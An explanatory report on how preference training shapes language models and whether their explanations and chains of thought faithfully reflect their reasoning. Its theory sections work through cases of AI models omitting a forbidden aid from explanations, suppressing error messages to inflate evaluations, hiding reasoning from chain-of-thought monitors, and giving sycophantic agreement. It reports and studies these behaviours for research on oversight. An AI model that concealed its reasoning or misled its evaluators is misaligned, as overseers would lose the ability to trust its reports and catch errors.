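# Opacity of reasoning in models trained on human preferences, and the limits of interpreting their decisions

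## How preference training works and what counts as a faithful explanation

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers shape most of the models behind chat assistants partly by preference training, in which people, or models standing in for them, compare answers, and the model is trained to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. If a user asks one of these assistants why it rejected an application, it will write an explanation, usually a fluent one. Researchers call the explanation faithful if it matches what happened inside the network, which fluency alone does not show. Preference training does not directly test faithfulness, because the judges compare the text of the answers and not the computation behind them.

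### From a pretrained model to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. "It continues you," as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, puts it. Given an exam question, a base model may well write the next exam question.

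Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. But good responses are expensive to write, and it is often easier to get people to say which of two answers is better, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The second stage therefore uses these comparisons for training.

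The standard account of that stage is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. SFT used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. For the comparisons, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because a reward model, rather than the contractors, judged the responses.

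The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They were judging responses to other people's requests and had to infer what those people wanted. Even so, the method worked well as measured by the contractors' preferences. They preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

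A reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single numerical score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that the score comes with no explanation, so a developer can't tell from it alone whether it reflects quality or some accident of the training data.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $A$ and $B$ for two responses, and $r(x,A)$ for the number that the reward model gives to $A$. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

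$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If $A$ has a reward of 2 and $B$ a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater picks $A$ about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 lead to the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Since the formula doesn't determine a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

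To train the reward model, developers take each pair in which a rater preferred $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser) and minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. With the rewards above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater did choose $A$ and 1.31 if the rater chose $B$. Surprising choices cost more, and training moves the scores to make the recorded choices less surprising. The formula attributes every choice to one underlying reward plus chance. A lasting disagreement between two groups of raters therefore enters the data in the same form as carelessness does.

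The language model then trains against this reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the strict sense, means solving

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. $D$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and the model's own responses to them. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one that came out of SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of $\pi$ have drifted from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and is zero when the two are identical. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

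In practice, training subtracts the penalty, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, from each response's reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the new model is twenty times as likely as the old one to write a certain response, its reward falls by about 0.3. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

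The first of those worries is practical. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Amazon researchers post-trained an open model of 106 billion parameters, notes that a higher score from their reward model did not always go with a better response. Instruction-following prompts were unsuitable for the stage that used this reward model, because it couldn't reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints. The researchers also penalized overlong responses, since responses had grown longer through the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful.

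### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs two trained models and a stage of reinforcement learning that is often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model with some algebra. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the RLHF objective, that its best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

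where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal model, in other words, keeps the starting model's repertoire and reweights it. With $\beta$ at 0.5, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

Nobody can use this solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

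$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The average is now taken over recorded comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Each fraction measures how much more likely the model in training is to write that response than the starting model was. At the first step the two models are the same, so both fractions equal 1 and the implied probability of preferring $y_w$ is 50%. Training lowers the loss by raising the first fraction relative to the second. The largest adjustments come from pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

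In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under the Bradley–Terry assumption, but they learn from different text. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, while RLHF scores responses the model has just written. Chang and colleagues chose RLHF for this reason.

### Checkable answers, and models that get both kinds of training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the judge. It checks, for example, whether the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model trained on, describes this as replacing the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier. A wrong answer gets no reward, however persuasive it is. The chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, gets no reward of its own. But when the answer passes,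 the update makes the whole output more likely, including the reasoning.

A persuasive style should therefore earn reward under preference training but not under a strict check. Many released models can't be sorted by this difference because they have been through both. Rufus-Air, for example, went through SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding with checkable rewards, then instruction following and three stages of tool use, and finally RLHF. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest to game, and they wanted to keep the model's exposure to it short. The human feedback was also indirect, since they collected no new human labels and took every reward from a publicly available reward model.

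The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides an even more useful record, with the data and intermediate models for every stage (SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning). Two details of the pipeline don't fit the usual terms. For the reasoning version of the model, no rater compared the DPO pairs. The "preferred" response came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the "rejected" one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the assumption that the larger model reasons better. Both responses included a chain of thought, so preference training acted on the reasoning text as well as the answer. The stage labelled RLVR also combined two kinds of reward. Automatic checks scored mathematics, code and instruction following, while a language-model judge gave chat responses scores between 0 and 1.

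Not every model gets the full sequence. Ettinger and colleagues remark that most recent open reasoning models used only some of these stages. Where a model did get several, the finished product says little about which stage caused what. The scores of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model show why:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
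| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a model judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO raised the chat score by more than nine points after SFT, and reinforcement learning then reversed the gain. The first and last columns alone don't show either change.

The same caution applies to behaviour closer to this report's subject. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer after the user objected. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stayed about the same during the reinforcement learning that followed. In the official versions of Tülu 3, an earlier open model with the same order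 of stages, the rate fell slightly from SFT to DPO, so the Olmo 3 result alone does not show that preference training generally increases this behaviour.

The difference seems to come from the preference data. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs from one large and one small model, as in Olmo 3, the rate more than doubled. When they trained Olmo 3 on such pairs with the labels swapped, so that the small model's responses counted as preferred, the rate dropped to 0.6%. So even a comparison between stages supports a claim only about one stage with one dataset, and "DPO makes models sycophantic" would be too broad.

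Training stages also interact. Ettinger and colleagues got larger gains from reinforcement learning after DPO than directly after SFT, so the effects of the stages don't simply add up. The cleanest comparisons come from models that skip stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, six of which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Most developers release only the final model, or no weights at all, so outsiders can't make these comparisons.

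### Four properties of an explanation

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. An applicant earns 3,000 a month, pays 1,440 of it towards existing debts, and lives in a poor district. The model refuses the loan and writes that debt payments take up 48% of the applicant's income, and that this is too high.

The explanation is *plausible* if readers find it convincing. A loan officer probably would, since heavy debt is a common reason to refuse a loan. Plausibility depends on readers and their expectations, and researchers can measure it without examining the model's internals or running it again.

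The explanation is *faithful* if the debts caused the refusal. If the model refuses nearly everyone from the applicant's district and would have approved the same finances at a better address, the explanation is unfaithful, though just as plausible. If the model had refused because the applicant typed the form in capital letters, and the explanation stated this, it would be faithful, but no loan officer would believe it. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the refusal was correct, since an explanation can give the real reason for a bad decision or the wrong reason for a sound one.

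Faithfulness comes in degrees, and the hard cases are common. If debts and district both contributed to a refusal but the model mentioned only the debts, its explanation named a real cause and omitted another. If either factor would have been enough alone, changing just one would not change the refusal, so a test that alters one factor at a time would suggest that neither mattered. "The factors that in fact produced the answer" is a workable definition, but researchers must still decide what counts as producing.

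An explanation is *legible* if a reader can follow it. The sentence about the 48% is legible. A chain of thought written in private abbreviations, or in a shifting mix of languages, might record every factor that mattered and still be useless to the loan officer. A legible explanation can also be unfaithful, because it can clearly state the wrong cause.

*Monitorability* is how well an observer can predict some property of the model's behaviour. The bank's auditor might want to know whether the applicant's district influences decisions, and might look in the chain of thought, the pattern of decisions over thousands of applications, or the network's internal state. If the chain of thought regularly mentions a "high-default area" before the refusals in question, while the letters to applicants cite only debt, the letters are unfaithful but the auditor can still catch the practice. A model could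 also explain 95 decisions in 100 faithfully and be useless to an auditor concerned with the other five. Because a model may be easy to monitor for one property and very hard to monitor for another, any claim about monitorability needs to specify both the property and the observer.

"Faithfulness" can also refer to a different property, *source faithfulness*, which means correctly reporting what an input document contains. If the loan file gives the debts as 1,440 and the model writes 1,440, it is faithful to the source, whatever its reason for refusing. If the model misreads the figure as 2,440, refuses on that basis and writes that debts of 2,440 are too high, it is unfaithful to the source even though it reports its own reason faithfully.

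Faithfulness to a source is easy to confuse with faithfulness to the model's own reasoning, because preference training has a decent record on the first. On tasks such as summarization, where everything in the output should come from the input, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, against 41% of GPT-3's. That is a real improvement in faithfulness to documents, but it isn't evidence about how accurately the model's explanations describe its own reasoning. Ouyang and colleagues did not present it as such, and wrote that measuring honesty would require comparing the output with the model's "belief", and that "the model is a big black box".

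### Activations, features and probes

Some researchers study what happens inside the network, and three terms recur in their work. *Activations* are the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes a text. For the loan application, there would be many thousands of them for each token, spread over the network's layers. Anyone who has the model's weights can see all of these numbers, but they have no labels.

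A *feature* is a direction or pattern in the activations that appears to stand for a concept, such as debt or a poor neighbourhood. Features seldom correspond one to one with neurons. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual obstacle, superposition, in which a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features overlap. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network, to separate them.

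A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. One could run the model on a thousand loan applications, label each by district, and train a probe to tell poor districts from rich ones. Marks and colleagues trained probes to estimate how much reward a text would have received during a preference-trained model's training. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations. To test whether the model used that information in refusing the loan, one must also change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

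## Theoretical arguments for and against hidden reasoning

Preference training rewards a model for what it writes. According to several arguments, this means a model's explanations may not match the real causes of its answers. According to others, a model has to rely on its written reasoning to solve hard tasks, however developers trained it. The two sets of arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different tasks.

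### A judge who sees only the text

One argument has three premises:

1. The judge, whether a person or a reward model, scores the text of a response and can't check it against the computation that produced it.
2. Some factor helps the model produce answers that the judge likes.
3. The judge gives a lower score to a response that admits to using that factor.

If all three premises hold, a model earns the highest reward by using the factor and leaving it out of the explanation. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) made this argument about chains of thought in *Truthful or Fabricated?* and also checked the third premise. They gave a language model mathematics problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and instructed it not to use the solution. A publicly available reward model scored correct answers above wrong ones, but it scored a correct answer lower if the reasoning mentioned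 using the book.

To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose also that using a forbidden aid raises its accuracy from 70% to 90%, and that admitting it used the aid lowers the reward by 0.5.

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Cost of admitting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the aid alone | 70% | none | 0.70 |
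| Use it and admit it | 90% | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Use it and omit it | 90% | none | 0.90 |

Training on this reward will favour the last row. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because training makes high-scoring text more likely.

Now suppose the judge detects undisclosed use with probability $d$ and deducts the same 0.5. Omission then earns $0.90 - 0.5d$ on average, which exceeds the 0.70 for not using the aid only while $d$ is below 0.4. Above 0.4, the model does best by not using the aid. Admission is never the best choice in this example, because it earns 0.40, which is less than the reward for not using the aid. It also earns less than omission unless detection is certain. Better detection would therefore make the model obey the rule without making it admit violations.

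Detection also has to rely on something other than the text, because a model that ignores the aid and one that uses it silently can write exactly the same response. If a wary rater slightly lowers the score of every response that doesn't mention the aid, both models lose the same amount, and omission keeps its lead of 0.20. Running each model with and without the aid would tell them apart. Ferreira and colleagues similarly propose showing the reward model evidence of what caused the answer, which directly challenges the first premise.

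The third premise concerns raters' preferences, which can change. If raters deduct 0.1 for admission instead of 0.5, using the aid and admitting it scores 0.80, which beats omission once $d$ is above 0.2. If they instead give a bonus of 0.05 for candour, admission scores 0.95 and beats omission even if omission is never detected. But a blind judge can't check confessions either, so a model that never used the aid could claim that it had and score 0.75 instead of 0.70.

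The argument gives no reason to expect a model to leave out factors that raters don't mind. It does give a reason to expect the bank's model from the previous section to leave out the applicant's district, because a loan officer would object to its use, but not the applicant's debts.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They model a human evaluator who sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever attempt seems better under that belief. Given unlimited comparisons of this kind, standard RLHF favours the system that looks best to the evaluator. If that system is not actually the best, then compared with the best one it must lead the evaluator to overrate it more ("deceptive inflation"), give up real performance so that the evaluator underrates it less ("overjustification"), or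 do both. The same holds for DPO, which learns from the same judgements.

In one example, an AI system installs software and can suppress error messages. When the log shows nothing about a package, the evaluator assigns some probability to the system having hidden a failed installation. If that probability is low enough, hiding errors earns the highest reward. In a small simulation, the behaviour switched at exactly the threshold the theory predicted. Suspicion can deter hiding in this case because an open attempt at installation leaves a message in the log, so the evaluator can tell it from a concealed one.

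The theorem applies to explanations only by analogy. Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the environment, and they deliberately set aside systems that tell the evaluator what happened, as an explanation does. They also show that the distortion vanishes if the evaluator knows precisely how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about it. They call this case unrealistic, but it shows that the distortion comes from the evaluator's ignorance and that better information about the system should reduce it.

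### From the answer to the reasoning

Developers of reasoning models often score only the final answer, which could help auditors. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that a chain of thought which nobody scores directly may contain things that training penalizes in answers. The model in the worked example might write "the solution is in the book, so copy it" in its reasoning, and then give the judge an answer that doesn't mention the book.

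Korbak and colleagues also explain why this separation may be imperfect. The same weights, or largely the same ones, produce both the reasoning and the answer. Training the answer to look good changes those weights, and nothing in the procedure confines the change to answers, so a habit of leaving out the book, learned on answers, may carry over to the reasoning. The separation may also weaken more slowly, through the reward model. If raters see the chain of thought when they compare responses, it may affect their choices, and a reward model trained on those choices will learn the preferences behind them. A developer who later uses that reward model on answers alone would still be applying those preferences.

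*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post that calls its own account tentative, describes a further route to hidden reasoning, one that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about the reasoning. It argues that because rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning before it, training strengthens reasoning that merely coincides with reward. Its main example is a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loans according to a hidden rule. When the rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, chains of thought that mentioned income tended to end in the right decision. When the rule was to approve those with a *negative* net income, mentioning income tended to lead to the wrong decision, and the model did better when it ignored income or played it down. Across the rules they tried, training tended to make the model mention the deciding factor more often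 if using that factor had gone with correct answers at the start, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones. The model still learned the reversed rules, even though its reasoning was about something else.

The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on answers can also change the reasoning, though it doesn't have to. A marker separates the two, and a network can learn to write differently on either side of it. Spillover could also make the reasoning more candid if raters reward answers that disclose awkward facts. Developers sometimes train on the reasoning directly, so preferences can shape it without spillover. Olmo 3's DPO pairs, for example, included chains of thought.

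### Many computations for one reward

Even if nobody minded an admission and a program checked the answers, the reasoning might not match the computation, because the reward depends only on the output and many different computations can lead to the same output. Since the reward can't select among them, the result depends on other things, such as the habits of the starting model or the order in which training happens to find solutions. In the loan example, a model that writes down an applicant's nationality and then acts on it gets the same reward as a model that acts on it silently.

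Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. They cut the chain of thought short at successive points, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability of its final answer with that under the full chain. The average difference is a score for the causal importance of the reasoning. A score near zero means the model's answer was set before it wrote any reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. The score fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

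They also measured whether a second model would reach the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning plus the question. That score fell on 17 tasks. Where both scores ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the reasoning seems to have contributed little on those tasks.

When Yu and colleagues added a bonus for either of the two scores to the reward, the scores rose and accuracy stayed about the same. This is more telling than the decline on roughly half the tasks, because it shows that the plain reward for correct answers was compatible both with reasoning that mattered and with reasoning that didn't, as the argument claims. The starting point also mattered. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 64 reasoning traces from a stronger model. Causal importance then ended at about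 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the traces. These results count against the assumption that rewarding correct answers yields honest reasoning, but they are encouraging for efforts to train for it.

Measuring how much a written explanation affects a model's answer doesn't prove whether the explanation is faithful. The model may work out the answer internally and then write down the same steps, so the explanation is accurate even though it has little effect on the answer. An explanation can also affect the answer strongly while leaving out another cause.

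*Vestigial reasoning in RL* also reports that when Arditi made the trained loan model answer without reasoning first, its agreement with the hidden rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% with an adjusted prompt. The post concludes that the model mostly didn't need its reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion is generous, because if guessing would get half the cases right, the model lost 52% of its advantage over guessing, or 37% with the adjusted prompt.

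### Hard tasks and written reasoning

The best reason to expect useful information in a chain of thought is the design of transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer computes each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can use what the network computed for earlier ones, but only in layers above the one that produced it. Information can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow therefore has to pass through the written text. Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from human writing and so tend to use words as people do. They conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a model must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand it.

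Needing to think out loud is different from having a *propensity* to do so. A model may write down its reasoning without needing to, which helps a monitor, but further training could remove that habit, whereas it can't remove a *necessity*.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a strict version of the architectural half of the argument. The task is to find the final orientation of an object, out of 60 possible ones, after a list of rotations is applied in order (mathematically, the word problem of the group $A_5$). A model that writes down the orientation after each rotation can solve the problem step by step. A single pass through the layers is a shallow circuit, which can do a great deal in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence. The paper defines the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit of a given depth and size can reach.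 For long lists of rotations, the ceiling is practically the same as guessing, 1 in 60. Whether shallow circuits really can't solve problems of this sort is not fully settled. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) notes that limits on somewhat deeper circuits rest on conjectures, though widely believed ones.

The central proof is short. Take any trained model, let it write its chain of thought, and replace the chain with filler before it answers. The filler contains nothing from the original reasoning, so everything behind the answer now fits into a fixed number of passes, which is again a shallow circuit. Its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, and so

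$$\text{accuracy lost by erasing the chain} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy with the chain} - \text{ceiling}$$

If a model gets 80% on a task with a ceiling of 30%, at least 50 percentage points depend on the content of its chain of thought. This holds whether the developer used preference training, checkable rewards or another method. A related theorem shows that if the model scores above the ceiling, no shallow computation could have produced its chain, even approximately, so the chain can't be merely decorative.

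Experimental results match the theory. Small transformers that He and colleagues trained with a chain of thought solved every list of up to 128 rotations. When filler replaced the chain, their accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the level of chance, and it also fell to chance after further reinforcement learning on final answers. Larger open models also did far worse without a chain on a version of the problem in words. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 62% of the four-rotation problems with its chain, but no model got above 3% without one.

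These drops in accuracy show that the trained models rely on the chain of thought, but not that they have to. Without it, the models also fell to chance on other groups for which the ceiling is 100%, so one pass would in principle have been enough.

The same caution applies to ordinary benchmarks. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered several open models' scores on mathematics problems by 52 to 82 points, but a finished chain usually states the answer, so the filler removes the answer as well as the reasoning. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the problems in one competition set right, and that half already contained the answer in 38% of cases.

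Neither the theorems nor the experiments require the chain of thought to be faithful or readable, as He and colleagues make clear. Korbak and colleagues also accept that a model could write out harmless-looking reasoning for a hard task and keep the incriminating part in its activations.

The bigger limitation is that many worrying behaviors take hardly any serial computation, such as refusing a loan because of the applicant's district, copying a solution from a book, or agreeing with a user. A model can do these things in one pass and then write a long derivation that had no effect on its answer. The necessity argument is therefore most reassuring about elaborate plans and offers little reassurance about bias or flattery. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks do require extended reasoning, but they treat this as an open question.

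The argument also depends on the architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between readable steps. This depth grows only slowly with the length of the text in a standard transformer, but in proportion to that length in a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from token to token. If a model fed its raw activations back to itself instead of words, the depth would grow with the number of times it did so. The depth would have no fixed limit if the model had a lasting, unreadable memory.

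### The pull of the starting model

RLHF penalises drift from the starting model, which should slow any move towards hidden reasoning. The formula for the ideal RLHF model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the starting model does not use the forbidden aid in 60% of cases, uses it and admits it in 30%, and uses it without admitting it in 10%. Suppose also that each behaviour is a single response that earns the average reward from the worked example.

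| Behaviour | Starting model | Strong penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) | Weak penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the aid alone | 60% | 66% | 44% |
| Use it and admit it | 30% | 18% | 1% |
| Use it and omit it | 10% | 16% | 55% |

Omission becomes somewhat more common with the strong penalty and becomes the usual behaviour with the weak one, where admission nearly disappears. The penalty only acts to preserve the starting model's behaviour. If that model already omitted the aid most of the time, the penalty would help to keep it that way.

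The penalty also works on the probability of words, so it's better at keeping text readable than at keeping it true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that pretraining, imitation of human responses and RLHF all push a model's text towards language that people understand. They rank chains of thought from models with only this training as the most interpretable of six kinds of intermediate computation. These rank above the chains of reasoning models, whose reinforcement learning adds a separate incentive to write whatever helps to solve the task. They consider that incentive weaker than the effect of pretraining so far, but warn that this could change if developers scale up this reinforcement learning.

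Korbak and colleagues trust prompted reasoning from ordinary chat models *less*, because training has pushed it to look helpful and harmless like any other output. Their position is compatible with the one above, despite seeming to oppose it, because legibility and faithfulness are different properties. Training a model to please readers encourages it to write clearly, but also to leave out what readers would dislike. A reasoning model trained only on correct answers is under less pressure to do either.

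### Unfaithfulness from other causes

Pretraining may also cause some of the opacity that is blamed on preference training. In human text, a refused loan usually comes with a remark about debts or income. A model that learned this pattern in pretraining will tend to write such a remark whatever caused the refusal, even if no rater rewarded it for leaving out the real cause.

A model may also lack the means to report its own computation. Korbak and colleagues use an account of information flow in which what the last layer computes as the model writes a word, such as "refused", can reach later tokens only through the word itself. The network can still use the lower layers' results from that moment, or repeat the calculation, so self-knowledge is still possible. But ordinary training never compares an explanation with the activations, so it does little to teach the model to report them accurately.

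If pretraining or poor self-access is the main cause, models should leave harmless factors out of their explanations as readily as embarrassing ones, even without preference training. If the main cause is raters' penalties, as in the blind-judge argument, the omissions should cluster on what raters dislike and increase over the course of preference training. These causes could also operate together. Ferreira and colleagues found a gap between what the model used and what it admitted using before they did any preference training of their own, but their starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the gap doesn't show which cause came first.

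### What theory leaves open

None of these arguments gives the size of an effect. The limits on transformers are the most precise of them, and even these are hard to turn into statements about actual models. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a theorem on which a model with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads per layer, head dimension $d$ and $p$ bits of precision must fail to chain $L$ functions in one pass if

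$$H \times d \times p \;\le\; n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $n$ is the length of the input. For a tiny model with two layers, eight heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 8,192. The theorem then guarantees failure only for inputs longer than $8192^{256}$ tokens, a number with 1,002 digits. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* accordingly uses the theorem to explain a mechanism and does not treat it as a forecast.

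In practice, transformers reach their limits much sooner. Without a chain of thought, the small transformers trained by He and colleagues could track about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These figures come from training runs, not from the proofs, and they don't carry over to large language models, which have far more layers and still failed on four rotations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the architecture of Google's Gemma 3 models permits at most 4,490 to 11,662 successive elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, between one token and the next, depending on the model. Nobody knows how many of these operations make up one step of a plan or an excuse.

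The blind-judge argument is just as sensitive to numbers that don't come from theory. If the forbidden aid raised accuracy by 2 points instead of 20, the detection rate at which omission stops being advantageous would drop from 40% to 4%, and occasional spot checks would be enough to deter it.

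## Studies of human raters and readers

The blind-judge argument depends on raters penalizing candour, or at least being unable to tell the real reason for an answer from a plausible story about it. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 are usually cited on whether people behave this way. They used models that are now old, and other researchers have since challenged or refined parts of the studies. The evidence is also indirect, because none of the studies had people choose between a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one.

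### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a mistake. To find out whether human preferences encourage it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A regression then predicted the crowd-workers' choices from these labels:

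$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more, and 0 if they don't differ, and $\alpha_i$ is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in reward split into interpretable parts.

The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. An agreeable response would therefore be chosen over an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time.

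Users are often right, however, and agreeing with them is then appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this with an automated grader that judges whether the user's claim is valid and then rates the response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In the Anthropic data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

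These averages don't show how much the datasets differed when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. The gap was then 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves, so the agreeable response endorsed the voter's own mistake. The datasets differ in many other ways, but this pattern would be expected if people forgive flattery more readily when it is directed at them.

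Sharma and colleagues also tested preferences more directly, with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd-workers without internet access chose between a response that convincingly agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They generally chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeable response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeable response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still scored higher 45% of the time. Explanations seem to raise a response's reward whether they support the misconception or correct it. The test was deliberately severe, since each agreeable response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

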